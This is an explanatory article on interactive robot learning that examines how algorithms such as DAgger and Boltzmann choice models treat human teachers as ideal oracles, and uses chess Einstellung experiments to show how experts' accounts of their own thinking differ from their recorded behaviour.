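# Treating human teachers as oracles in interactive robot learning, and the gap between what people say they do and what they do

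## What does it mean to treat a human teacher as an oracle?

In interactive robot learning, a person teaches a robot while it acts, and each influences what the other does next. The person might guide the robot through a task, correct it partway, or signal that its last move was bad. Engineers who build such systems often treat the teacher as an oracle, a source that gives correct, immediate and consistent answers whenever the robot needs them. But human teachers have ordinary lapses, such as looking away or pressing the wrong button. They also have an imperfect view of their own teaching, so what they report doing can differ from what a recording shows.

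### A robot arm, a cup and two buttons

*Modeling Variation in Human Feedback with User Inputs* (Huang, Aronson and Short, 2024) uses a simple task in which a robot arm has to put a plastic cup down over a Sphero, a ball-shaped robot that can roll but stays still here. A person watches and presses one button on a controller when the arm does well and another when it does badly.

The state describes the situation at a given moment, which in this task is the position of the arm's hand and its distance from the ball. An action is a move the arm can make: left, right, forward, backward, or putting the cup down. After each action the robot receives a reward, a number that encodes the aim of the task. A catch earns 100 points, a missed attempt loses 100, and every step subtracts one, so six moves followed by putting the cup down for a catch total 93. The policy is the rule, usually a trained network,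 that the robot uses to choose an action in each state.

Reinforcement learning is the search, by trial and error, for the policy that collects the most reward. As Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics*, write it, the best policy is the one that maximises

E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

where R(sₜ, aₜ) is the reward for taking action a in state s at step t, E is the average over the runs that a policy produces, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The buttons are useful because the reward in the cup task comes late. Apart from the one-point charge per step, the arm gets no sign of whether it is on the right path until it brings the cup down. A person can see much sooner that it has turned the wrong way.

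*Human-Interactive Robot Learning*, by Baraka, Idrees and colleagues, sets four conditions for interactive robot learning. At least one robot interacts with at least one person, the robot's performance improves because of the interaction, what the person does influences the robot, and what the robot does influences the person's input. One of the paper's examples is a kitchen robot that asks for a demonstration when it has to use a new tool. The cup experiment meets these conditions only in part, since the arm replayed recorded runs and no button press changed what it did. Replaying runs was a sensible way to study how people press buttons, because the participants judged the same small set.

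An oracle is a rather poor fit for the condition about the robot's influence on the person, because the way it answers never changes, even though its answers depend on what the robot has just done.

### What the four teaching signals ask of a person

A teaching signal is anything a teacher gives the robot to learn from. Baraka and colleagues sort the common ones into demonstration, correction, evaluation and ranking.

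To demonstrate, the teacher performs the task, perhaps by steering the robot's arm with a joystick or moving it by hand. The robot records pairs of states and actions. Demonstrations are concrete and often come naturally, but the teacher has to be able to do the task with the equipment at hand, and the recording covers only the situations the teacher encountered.

A teacher gives a correction after seeing the robot make a mistake. For example, if the cup is one move too far left, the teacher nudges the arm right. A correction takes less work than a full demonstration, but the teacher must notice the error and know a better action in that state. When the person takes over from the robot to supply corrective actions, researchers call it an intervention.

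In evaluative feedback, the teacher marks the robot's behaviour as good or bad, as if pressing one of two buttons. Like a dog trainer with a clicker, the teacher has to recognise good behaviour but doesn't necessarily have to be able to produce it. A bad mark doesn't show the robot what to do instead, and Celemin and colleagues warn that undoing one mistaken punishment can take many more signals.

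Ranking requires even less of the teacher, who watches two or more runs and puts them in order. People with little knowledge of the task can often do this. But a preference for one run doesn't show which of its moves made it better, and comparison becomes hard when all the options are poor. Baraka and colleagues give the example of someone wearing an exoskeleton who must choose between two bad gaits. Spoken language can combine several of these signals. For example, "not there, a bit to the right" is both an evaluation and a correction.

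Other ways of sorting the signals exist. *Teaching is a Process* (2026) starts from what people said they would do to teach a robot and arrives at five groups, one of which is deliberate restraint, where the teacher holds back to let the robot work alone or to see whether it has learned. (It also uses "oracle" in a narrower sense than usual, for a teacher who supplies facts about the goal or the setting.)

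### The properties of an oracle

An oracle gives a signal for every action if the algorithm requires one, however long training lasts. A human teacher doesn't respond to every action, and may sometimes withhold feedback deliberately as a way of teaching.

An oracle also answers immediately. Each sideways or forward move in the cup task takes 1.2 seconds, so if a teacher presses "bad" a second and a half after a move starts, the robot is already making the next one. If the algorithm credits each press to the latest action, it applies the "bad" to a move the teacher didn't object to.

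Judging whether feedback is correct also requires a standard. Huang and colleagues used a fully trained policy. Approval is correct if the arm's action is the one that policy would have chosen, and disapproval is correct otherwise. Suppose the ball lies two moves left and two moves forward. Going left first and going forward first are equally good, but if the trained policy goes left, a person who approves of going forward is counted as wrong. The trained policy behind their simulated oracle was also good but not perfect, catching the ball in 90% of 30 consecutive runs. "Correct" in such experiments means "in agreement with the trained policy", and some apparent human errors may be differences of opinion about method.

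Consistency means that the teacher gives the same signal whenever the robot takes the same action in the same state. Celemin and colleagues represent the teacher as a feedback function, a rule that turns what the robot has done into a signal. They acknowledge that a person's understanding of the task may change while teaching, but they hold the function fixed "for simplicity".

Finally, an oracle has a fixed goal and can express it. A simulated oracle, a program that stands in for the teacher, usually has an optimal policy or known ground truth that defines success before the first trial. A human teacher's objective is usually implicit, and it can shift. *Power to the People*, by Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, describes music students who were training a program to turn gestures into sounds, some of whom adjusted their goals to what the program proved able to learn. Sometimes a teacher does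 not yet have much of a goal to express. In *Situated Participatory Design* (2023), researchers asked older adults how a mail-delivery robot should behave. One resident could not say what it should do once it entered the room, and expected to find out by experiencing it. When the researchers acted the scene out, the same person talked to the robot naturally and gave it instructions about the mail.

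### Three different claims

Treating a human teacher as an oracle can mean assuming that the teacher's signals are right, that a program can stand in for the teacher in experiments, or that the teacher can accurately describe their own behaviour. Each assumption can be true even if the other two are false.

Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) observe in *Q-OIL* that researchers in this area mostly develop algorithms with simulated people standing in for real ones, because experiments with real robots and real people are slow and expensive. *Old Experience, New Lessons* (2026) uses a typical simulated oracle. The program computes the optimal action, takes control when the robot's action differs from it by more than a set threshold, steers for a fixed number of steps and hands control back. As training goes on, it lets the robot act for longer between checks, to imitate a person who steps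 in less as the robot improves. Using a simulated oracle makes experiments repeatable, because every algorithm faces the same teacher.

A simulated teacher has to resemble the people it replaces, so if people make mistakes, it should make them too. Teegavarapu and colleagues deliberately took their simulated teacher's corrections from a half-trained policy that succeeds in roughly 50 to 70% of attempts, because the corrections they had recorded from eight participants were well short of optimal. *Newtonian Action Advice* (2018) points out that an oracle also differs from people in never getting frustrated with the robot or confused by it, so tests with oracles alone will not reveal that a teaching method frustrates people.

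A human teacher's account of their own behaviour can differ from what they actually do. This is easy to overlook when working with a simulated oracle, because its code is a complete account of its behaviour. *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill* (Bratko, 1997) reports an example in people. Eight students practised on a simulated cart with a pole balanced on top, pushing it left or right to bring it to the middle of its track without letting the pole fall. They saw only four moving bars and did not know what they were controlling. Two who had managed the task at least once then tried to write their method down as a program. After about a week, their final version got the cart to the centre, but the pole fell soon afterwards. One of them later gave recordings of his own control actions to a learning program and obtained several controllers that worked, most of them much shorter than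 his handwritten ones.

The comparison is imperfect because the student knew what the system was and could see an animation of it by the time he made those recordings. The two students also complained that their program could use only the current readings, whereas they had relied on how long a reading had kept moving in one direction. That can't be the whole explanation, since the learned controllers also worked from current readings. Those controllers didn't copy the student's technique either, and one of them switched the direction of the push about five times as often as he did. The students suspected that some of their decisions were reflexes they were unaware of. Similarly, Bratko reports that crane operators' instructions never worked as control programs.

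### Said, done and wanted

It helps to distinguish what a person says they do, what they do, and what they want the robot to do. The first is a self-report, and the second is behaviour measured from logs, eye tracking or recorded actions. The difference between these two is the say-do gap. What the person wants is harder to determine because researchers can only infer it from what the person says and does.

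A teacher in the cup task might say afterwards that she marked every move, even though the log shows that she marked nearly all the early moves in each run but few near the end, when she was watching the cup come down. This would be an honest mistake, since keeping count was never part of her job. Amershi and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a professional cellist discovered while training a gesture recogniser that her bowing was less precise than she had believed.

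What the teacher does can also differ from what she wants. She might approve a robot arm's clumsy sideways move to encourage it, because it has stopped drifting away, even though she wants a straight path. Demonstrations have the same problem. In *Showing versus Doing* (2026), people moved across a grid of tiles either just to do the task or to show it to a learner. They returned to tiles they had already visited an average of 1.38 times when showing the task, compared with 0.10 times when just doing it. When showing, they also visited a greater variety of coloured tiles, the kind the learner was unsure about. A robot that treated these demonstrations as ordinary attempts at the task would learn to revisit tiles too.

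What the teacher says can also differ from what she wants, even when she chooses every number deliberately. Suppose she writes the reward herself and, to speed up learning, adds five points for each step the cup spends next to the ball. After the one-point penalty per step, hovering earns four points a step, so thirty steps earn 120, more than the catch itself. With no discounting, the highest-scoring policy is to hover until time is nearly up and only then catch the ball.

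Specialists make this kind of mistake too. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues had 30 expert practitioners write rewards for a simple grid game, and 53% produced a reward function that failed to encode the task. The experts tended to score each situation on its own, whereas a reinforcement learning algorithm adds up the scores over a whole run. The same mismatch causes the problem in the hovering example. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes treating a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, given the training situations they had in mind, and inferring the real aim from it. What people want does not always match what they do, either. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) found that people prefer the driving style they think is their own, which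 is more defensive than the way they drive.

### Where self-reports enter a project

Self-reports enter a robot learning project at several points, though they are often called something else. Early on, researchers hold interviews, workshops or focus groups in which future users and experts such as therapists describe what the robot should do. *LEADOR* (2021) argues that this limits how much the experts can contribute directly, and proposes that they teach the robot themselves, on site and in real time. The experts then use their skill instead of describing it. Self-reports also enter as instructions, when a programmer turns an operator's explanation into rules or a robot carries out a spoken command.

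Reward design is a form of self-report in which people express what they want as numbers. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners to tune eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander, using an expert's choices between pairs of video clips. Some participants saw only the total reward their weights gave each clip, and agents trained on their final rewards landed on the pad 20% of the time. Others also saw a score for how well their weights agreed with the expert's choices, and their agents landed on the pad 63% of the time. With five people in one group and six in the other, the size of that difference is uncertain. The score also depends on another self-report, the expert's stated preferences. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), which introduced the score, cautions that it could mislead if those preferences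 do not reflect what the person believes.

Questionnaires usually come last. Muslimani and colleagues used a standard one on workload, in which people rate such things as their own effort and frustration. Self-report is reasonable there because the researcher wants to know about the person's experience. It is riskier to ask how quickly or strictly someone gave feedback, because the answer may not match the log. Huang and colleagues compared the two. After twenty minutes of pressing buttons to give feedback, their participants adjusted sliders until a simulated oracle gave feedback the way they believed they had. For three of the four traits that the researchers then checked against the log, they found no statistically significant match.

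## Why do robot learning systems assume ideal teachers?

A learning algorithm needs a rule for turning a person's signals into changes in the robot's policy, and the simplest rule is to take every signal as correct. It is also easier to prove that an algorithm works if the teacher never changes, and to test it if a program can simulate the teacher. For example, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), an algorithm that many later methods build on, assumes that the teacher's signals are correct.

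### How DAgger works

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, developed DAgger to fix a weakness of plain imitation, in which a robot learns only from recorded demonstrations. When the robot makes a small mistake, it can end up in a situation that no recording covers, where it is more likely to make another. This happened when they trained a program to play the video game Super Mario Bros. Their expert always jumped over obstacles from some distance away, so the program had no example of what to do right next to one, and Mario often got stuck there.

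DAgger collects the teacher's answers in the situations the robot reaches by itself:

1. The teacher performs the task while the system records each state and the teacher's action in it.
2. The system trains a policy to predict the teacher's action from the state.
3. The robot performs the task with this policy, mistakes included.
4. The teacher labels every state the robot visited with the action they would have taken there.
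5. The system adds these labels to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole pool.
6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat for a set number of rounds, and the system keeps the policy that does best on a validation test.

In a racing game, a human expert supplied steering labels for about 1,000 images in each one-lap round. After 15 rounds, the kart never fell off the track, whereas plain imitation did not improve with more data.

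Labelling every state correctly is hard for a person, especially when the robot keeps acting regardless of the labels. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) point out that teachers then see less of the effect of their own actions, which may make their labels worse.

### What the error bounds promise

DAgger became influential partly because it came with a guarantee. Suppose a task takes T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and J(π) is the expected total cost of a run with policy π. The teacher's policy is π*. If a robot trained by plain imitation picks a different action from the teacher with probability ε, measured in the states the teacher visits, then

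J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

The T² arises because the robot has T chances to slip, and one slip can put it off course for all the steps that remain. The bound is better for a policy whose error rate is ε in the states that it visits itself:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. With enough data in each round, DAgger finds a policy that meets this second bound to within a constant, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT.

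For a task of 100 steps with an error rate of 1% and u equal to 2, the extra cost under plain imitation is at most 100, which guarantees nothing because a 100-step run can't cost more than that. Under the second bound, the extra cost is at most 2. Doubling the task's length quadruples the first figure and doubles the second. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) cautions that DAgger's bounds depend on assumptions about the learning procedure and do not guarantee good performance from limited data.

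Both bounds compare the robot with the teacher. If the teacher's way of doing the task scores 30 and the best possible way scores 10, where lower is better, the second bound allows the robot to score about 32. The score can measure any kind of success, including how well the robot does what the teacher wants, but the algorithm never observes it and learns only from the teacher's actions. So if a teacher wants a straight path but keeps choosing actions that follow a detour, the robot can learn the detour perfectly and still satisfy the bound.

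The teacher's skill also matters because u stays small only if the teacher can recover quickly from the robot's mistakes. Otherwise, u may grow in proportion to T, and the second bound is no better than the first. Consistency matters as well. If a teacher steers left around an obstacle half the time and right the other half, in exactly the same state, a policy that always makes the same choice there will disagree with half of the labels, even though either way works.

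These demands are reasonable if the teacher is a program, as it often was. In Ross and colleagues' three tests of DAgger, only the racing game had a human teacher. The Mario expert was a planning algorithm with full access to the game's internal state, and it could simulate the exact result of each action. The third test was handwriting recognition, and its data already contained the correct letters. Celemin and colleagues likewise allow the teacher in imitation learning to be another system, such as a planner too slow to run on the robot itself. The word "oracle" describes such teachers almost literally, but it becomes an idealisation when the same mathematics is applied to people.

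Later versions of DAgger require less labelling. In ThriftyDAgger, the robot requests help only in situations that are new to it or look risky. In HG-DAgger ("human-gated" DAgger), a person watches and takes over when the robot struggles, so they don't have to label everything but must notice trouble in time. According to Zhu and colleagues, earlier work on imperfect teachers mostly examined wrong actions and assumed that people step in immediately after an error. In their example, a robot veers off its path towards a tree. If the person takes over just before the robot would crash, it learns to avoid trees but may not learn to stay on the path.

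### The Boltzmann model of human choice

Researchers know that people don't always choose the best action, so many algorithms use a softer human model, meaning an assumption about how a person's signals arise from what they know and want. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes the Boltzmann model as the most popular one of its kind for inferring rewards. It makes the probability of an action rise exponentially with the action's value:

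P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

Q(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and acting well from then on, and the sum runs over all available actions. β, often called the rationality parameter, controls how reliably the person chooses well. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows the person comes closer to always picking the best action.

In the cup task, when the ball is six moves away, a move towards it is worth 93 points and a move in the opposite direction is worth 91, because it wastes one step going and another coming back. If these were the only options, a person with β = 1 would choose the better move 88% of the time. A person with β = 0.1 would choose it 55% of the time, and one with β = 5 would make about one mistake in 22,000 choices.

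The robot uses the formula in reverse, taking the person's choice and inferring what they want. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) shows that this works for many teaching signals if each one is treated as a choice from a set of options. In a comparison, the options are the two runs the person sees. In a demonstration, they are all the runs the person could have shown, and in a physical correction, they are all the ways the person could have pushed the robot's arm.

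Suppose a robot thinks its user is equally likely to want speed or smooth motion, and the user picks the faster of two runs. The faster run is worth two points more than the other to someone who wants speed, and two points less to someone who wants smoothness. With β = 1, the robot's estimated probability that the user wants speed rises from 50% to 88%. With β = 5, the robot becomes practically certain after this single choice, even if the user pressed the wrong button. This helps explain why *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that overestimating β is particularly harmful.

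Jeon and colleagues give a principled argument for the Boltzmann model. They consider a person whose choices fall short of the best option by a fixed amount on average. Many patterns of choice fit this description. The Boltzmann pattern is the most spread out of them, so using it adds the fewest assumptions about the person.

Still, the model treats mistakes as random and independent of one another. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, illustrate the problem with a commuter who has three routes to work. Route B is the shortest, but the commuter takes route A four days in a row. If it is already known that the commuter wants a short trip, the Boltzmann model still predicts route B on the fifth day, with the same probability as before. Most people would guess route A, because habits and biases tend to persist.

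Repeated errors can be worse when the robot does not know the goal. Suppose a teacher approves of clumsy sideways moves because she wants to encourage the arm. Random slips would average out over time, but she approves every time, so each approval makes it look more likely that she wants sideways moves.

The model also assumes that people know what they want. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which concerns language models trained on human preferences, explicitly assumes that people's preferences come from an underlying reward function, or that it is at least reasonable to model them that way. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that the Boltzmann model describes someone who fails to maximize a reward, but does not by itself describe someone who is still learning or exploring. It is therefore a poor fit for the older adult who had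 to act out a mail delivery before deciding what the robot should do.

How much these flaws matter depends on the task. Laidlaw and Dragan found that in some settings the Boltzmann model predicted people's actions no better than a random baseline. But the model can still be useful for learning a reward even when it is wrong about why people make mistakes. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* reports that a Boltzmann model can approximate many known systematic biases if the robot learns β from the person instead of using a default.

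### A review of 18 papers

Huang and colleagues reviewed 18 papers to see how researchers use simulated oracles. They included only work on robots that learn from evaluative feedback, preference labels or corrective demonstrations, whether the feedback came from people or programs. Thirteen papers came from a search of three leading conferences: Human-Robot Interaction, the Conference on Robot Learning, and Robotics: Science and Systems. The search covered 2020 to 2023, except for the 2023 Conference on Robot Learning. They chose the other five through Google Scholar as foundational work, including one on TAMER, an early method for learning from evaluative feedback.

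Three of the 18 papers used only simulated feedback from an oracle, five used only people, and ten used both. Every oracle based its feedback on ground truth or a fully trained policy, and most gave perfect, immediate feedback. One paper added a second oracle that was wrong 32.7% of the time, to imitate a non-expert teacher.

Eleven papers acknowledged that people and oracles give feedback differently, though each discussed only one or two differences, such as mistakes, delays or missing feedback. Huang and colleagues later combined these differences into a feedback model with five attributes.

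The review covers too few papers, five of them handpicked, to give a precise figure for the whole field. It does show that papers using an oracle usually tested on people too. But it counts papers by where their feedback came from, and an algorithm tested entirely with people can still treat every button press as correct.

### The case for simulated oracles

The most obvious argument for assuming an ideal teacher is that human supervision takes too much time. In its online simulations, *Old Experience, New Lessons* compared seven methods on five tasks, with three repetitions of each and 250 supervised runs per repetition, for a total of 26,250 runs. Watching each run for one minute would take a person more than 400 hours. Collecting preferences also takes a lot of human effort. Zhu and colleagues cite a study of Atari games that needed over 5,500 human labels for each policy, and note that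 most research on learning robot behaviour from preferences uses an oracle for this reason.

A simulated oracle also makes comparisons fairer. When *Newtonian Action Advice* compared an algorithm that learns from advice with one that learns from praise and criticism, both oracles used the same table of recommended actions. One told the learner which action to take, and the other praised the learner if it had taken the recommended action and criticized it if it hadn't. Any difference in the results therefore came from the form of the teaching and the way each algorithm used it. Two human teachers could not be matched this closely. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) gives reproducibility as its reason for using a path planner as the teacher. The planner takes over when the robot stalls or is about to collide, and follows only part of its planned path before handing back control, as a person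 might.

Safety is another reason. A half-trained robot can move in dangerous ways, and a person can give it a dangerous instruction by mistake. Baraka and colleagues recommend simulators as an intermediate step, provided they model the robot's surroundings accurately.

Oracles are also useful for early debugging. If an algorithm can't learn from a teacher who is always right, there is little point in recruiting participants before fixing it. Huang and colleagues trace the idea to "Oz of Wizard", a 2009 proposal motivated by the difficulty of running large user tests at every stage of development. The name reverses "Wizard of Oz", a method in which a person secretly operates the robot.

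These are good arguments for starting with an oracle, but they don't show that success with one will carry over to people. Baraka and colleagues object that current algorithms often treat teachers as "static, reliable sources of information", when real teachers change their strategies and become tired or frustrated. They add that poor teaching is hard to tell apart from a poor model of what the user wants, because the robot receives unexpected signals in either case. They still use a steady teacher as a reference point, since their list of desirable properties includes settling on acceptable behaviour when the teaching stays the same and, separately, adapting when it changes.

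### What recent methods assume

In November 2026, *Old Experience, New Lessons* still used an optimal simulated teacher in every experiment except the last, in which a person corrected a robot picking tomatoes. The paper's method trains the policy to choose actions close to the teacher's correction, within a set fraction of the distance between that correction and the robot's intended action. The fraction was 0.1 for the simulated teacher and 0.01 for the person, so the robot had to follow the person's corrections even more closely. With the person teaching, it succeeded in 80% of 20 trials. Treating a person's corrections as almost exact can evidently work, at least with a capable teacher and a task like this one.

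Much current work starts from a vision-language-action model, a large network that takes in camera images and a written or spoken instruction and outputs robot movements. These models can already do many tasks, and researchers use human corrections to deal with the failures that remain. *OopsieRecover* (2026) observes that interactive imitation methods generally treat corrections as more examples of the right action in a given state, which is also how DAgger treats its labels.

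Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*, make the assumption explicit. Besides the robot's policy, their method trains a network to estimate how far the robot is from finishing the task. It then labels each recorded action "positive" or "negative", depending on whether it did sufficiently better than that estimate predicted. The policy learns from all the recordings and their labels, and is then run with the label set to "positive" to get the better behaviour. Human corrections are always labelled "positive" without being tested. They call this reasonable "if we assume that human experts always provide good corrective actions".

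Amin and colleagues concede that even expert operators cannot guarantee interventions of consistent quality. They use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and to help the robot discover things it would not try by itself, while much of the finer improvement comes from the robot's own practice. This limits the damage a bad correction can do. The full method more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour on some of the hardest tasks, and one robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. We can't tell from these results how much better the method would have done if the corrections had gone through the same test as everything else.

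Other researchers have begun to relax the assumption. *BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing methods for improving these models by reinforcement learning on real robots either can't use human corrections or use them all in the same way. Its method predicts how a person would correct a movement and how much such corrections vary in each direction. If operators agree closely on a gripper's height but not on its sideways position, for example, the policy has to stay near the human correction in height but has more freedom sideways. Across four tasks, the method succeeded 91.2% of the time on average, compared with 57.5% for one that used corrections without this distinction. But it treats consistent corrections as reliable even when they are wrong. If an operator always holds the gripper slightly too high, the method will keep the policy close to that height.

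Researchers have also studied teachers' delays in intervening. Teegavarapu and colleagues note that simulated teachers often intervene as soon as a single action looks poor enough, but the people they recorded did not follow this pattern. Zhu and colleagues instead model a teacher who intervenes once recent errors add up to more than a threshold. A distracted teacher has a higher threshold and so intervenes later. The method still assumes that the teacher's actions are optimal after they take over.

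It also needs a rough estimate of the threshold each time, to work out which of the robot's earlier actions were to blame. When the teacher is a person, the researchers ask them for this estimate. They don't expect precise numbers, because people often get them wrong, but they assume that experts are "generally aware of the extent of their delays in hindsight". The method allows for a teacher who reacts late, but still depends on that teacher's account of how late they were.

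## What did the chess experiments show about experts' accounts of their own thinking?

A robot learning method that uses teachers' own reports of how late they stepped in depends on the teachers having noticed what they were doing. Chess is a good way to test whether experts notice, because ratings measure each player's strength, anyone can verify a short forced win move by move, and a camera can record which squares a player looks at. In the best-known of these experiments, strong players said they were looking for a better solution, but they mostly looked at the squares that mattered to the solution they had already found.

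### Luchins's water jugs

The chess experiments grew out of a puzzle about water. In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins asked people how they would measure out an amount of water with three jugs, if they could only fill each jug to the brim. Scientific American's *Why Your First Idea Can Blind You to a Better One*, which two of the chess researchers wrote, gives an example in which the jugs hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the target is 100. The answer is to fill the largest jug, pour 21 units into the first jug, and then fill the smallest jug from it twice:

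127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100

After several problems of this kind, Luchins set one with jugs of 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20. The practised method still works, since 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20, but 23 − 3 = 20 is quicker. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts—Reality or myth?*, report that over 80% of participants missed the shorter method in such problems. Luchins then set a problem that the practised method could not solve, such as measuring 25 units with jugs of 28, 76 and 3, where 28 − 3 gives the answer but the longer method gives 42. At this stage 64% of participants failed, compared with 5% of a control group who had skipped the practice problems.

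Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, from a German word for a mental set. It occurs when something familiar in a problem brings an idea to mind, and that first idea keeps the person from finding a better one.

Participants had practised on only five problems, so the result left open whether people with years of experience would make the same mistake. In 1990 Pertti Saariluoma gave 12 chess players four positions that they could win with the same well-known sequence, then a fifth where that sequence worked but two shorter wins were available. Ten of the 12 missed both shorter wins. But Saariluoma had asked for a checkmate as fast as possible, which gave the players little reason to look further. He also did not check whether those who missed the shorter wins could find them when the familiar sequence was unavailable, so some of them may not have known the idea behind those wins.

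### The smothered mate experiment

*Why good thoughts block better ones* (2008), by Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, added eye tracking to find out why experts miss the better solution. The players were Candidate Masters, rated roughly 2000 to 2200 on the Elo scale, which measures strength from results against other rated players. The average rating is 1500 and the standard deviation is 200, so these players were about three standard deviations above the average rated player, though well below a Grand Master.

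The researchers asked the players to find the shortest way for White to win. Both winning sequences begin with White's queen giving check on e6, which drives Black's king into the corner. The familiar win takes five moves and ends in a "smothered mate", a pattern young players learn early. White's knight gives a series of checks, and White then sacrifices the queen next to Black's king, forcing Black's rook to capture it. The rook now blocks the king's escape, so the knight can deliver checkmate. The shorter win takes three moves. White's queen goes to h6 on the second move, and Black cannot stop it from giving checkmate on the third.

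A second group of Candidate Masters looked at a control position that differed only in where one black bishop stood. The bishop now guarded a square that White's knight needed for the familiar smothered mate, so that win no longer worked, but the three-move win still did.

To analyse the eye movements, the researchers picked out three squares that mattered only for the smothered mate (f7, g8 and g5) and four that mattered only for the shorter win (b2, h6, h7 and g7). They looked separately at each player's first ten seconds and at the last five seconds before the player announced a solution, and divided the time in between into four equal parts.

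None of the players who saw the position with both wins found the shorter one, but everyone in the control group did. In their 2010 review of this work, *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet report that all the players in the first group said they had looked for a shorter solution after spotting the smothered mate. But while they believed they were looking for alternatives, they kept looking at the smothered mate squares and spent little time on the squares needed for the shorter win. The control group divided their attention evenly at first, then turned to the key squares shortly before announcing the answer.

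According to Scientific American, the first group had only five players, too few to estimate how often Candidate Masters in general would miss the shorter win. The researchers' other 2008 paper makes the result more convincing, because 11 different Candidate Masters saw the same position and none found the shorter win either.

The players who had missed the three-move win in the first position found it in the control position. When the researchers told them that it had also been available in the first position, one of them refused to believe it: "It is a different problem; it must be." The earlier idea was still slowing them down. Although they already knew almost the whole board, they took an average of 78 seconds to solve the control position, while players who had not seen the first position took 37 seconds.

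Nothing suggests that the players were making excuses. They had been told to find the shortest win, and they were shocked to learn what they had missed. Their account may even have been true in a narrow sense, since a player who tries to save a move somewhere in the smothered mate is looking for a shorter solution, but keeps looking at the same squares. But the account overstated the breadth of the search. Anyone who heard it would have thought that the player had considered the rest of the board and found nothing there.

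### How the effect changes with skill

*Inflexibility of experts* used the same two positions, without eye tracking, to measure how the effect varies with playing strength. The experts saw the position with both wins first. Those who missed the shorter win then saw the control position, and all of them found it there. Weaker players saw only the control position, to establish how hard the shorter win was to find by itself.

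| Players | Number | Found the shorter win when both were possible | Found it in the control position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Masters | 6 | 100% | not needed |
| International Masters | 6 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 11 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Masters | 11 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 8 | – | 63% |
| Class B | 8 | – | 13% |
| Class C (average players) | 8 | – | 0% |

Bilalić and colleagues compare the experts' scores in the third column with the weaker players' scores in the fourth. International Masters did about as well with the familiar win on the board as Class A players did without it, Masters did about as well as Class B players, and Candidate Masters did as badly as average players. In each case, the familiar win reduced the experts to the level of players about three standard deviations weaker, who would have almost no chance of beating them in a game.

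These groups are small, and because the Candidate Masters scored zero, we can't tell how far they fell. But a second experiment, in which 36 other experts looked for the best move in less artificial positions, produced a similar figure. On the four harder problems, the strongest group found the best move 92% of the time, Masters 69% and Candidate Masters 35%. Without the familiar move to distract them, the weaker players had corresponding scores of 91%, 66% and 47%.

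The experts in the first experiment also thought aloud while they worked, and their commentary shows why a report of searching is weak evidence. Every expert noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for a shorter solution. The Grand Masters found it after a median of seven seconds, while the Candidate Masters looked for a median of eight seconds before settling on the smothered mate. So a Grand Master and a Candidate Master could honestly give the same description of what they were doing, but only the Grand Master would find the answer. The similar times also make it unlikely that the weaker experts failed because they weren't trying.

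Experts were also poor at predicting how their peers would perform. The researchers showed both solutions to 12 other players, with an average rating of 2231, and asked how many players at each level would find the shorter one. They guessed 86% of International Masters, 74% of Masters and 59% of Candidate Masters, but the true figures were 50%, 18% and 0%. One player told the researchers to find a harder problem because no Master would miss the shorter win. These players had seen the answer before making their predictions, and a solution tends to look obvious once someone has pointed it out. An engineer who reviews an expert's demonstration and already knows a better way to do the task has the same problem.

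In a third experiment, twelve specialists in a particular opening saw a position where a standard plan works, then one where a small change makes it fail, and finally one where further changes make it work again. Four of the five Grand Masters chose the right plan in the last position, and none of the other seven players did. This time most of the players mentioned the right plan and rejected it. They accurately reported what they had considered but misjudged the plan, so experts who choose badly don't always misreport their thinking.

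Together, the three experiments don't support the idea that expertise makes people rigid. The strongest players most often found the better move despite having a familiar one available. The Candidate Masters also found it when it was easy enough, as all of them did in a fifth, easier problem.

### When the familiar move is a mistake

The smothered mate wins the game, so choosing it only delayed the win by two moves. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, tested whether the effect would persist if the familiar move seriously hurt the player's position. They tracked the eyes of 17 experts, with an average Canadian rating of 2223, and 17 novices, all active club players without a rating. Each player had up to three minutes per position to choose White's best move.

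Four of the 12 positions contained a trap, and the rest were there to disguise the purpose of the experiment. In each trap, a familiar checkmate seemed available in one corner of the board, but the defending pieces prevented it, and the best move was elsewhere. In one of these positions, the familiar move was still good for White, though not the best. In the other three, it was a blunder that lost material or badly weakened White's position.

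When the familiar move was good, eight of the 17 experts and eight of the 17 novices chose it. These players kept looking at that corner throughout, and the experts among them were no better than the novices at looking away. The nine experts who chose the best move spent less and less of their time looking at the corner. When the familiar move was a blunder, none of the experts chose it, most of the novices avoided it, and both groups gradually moved their attention elsewhere.

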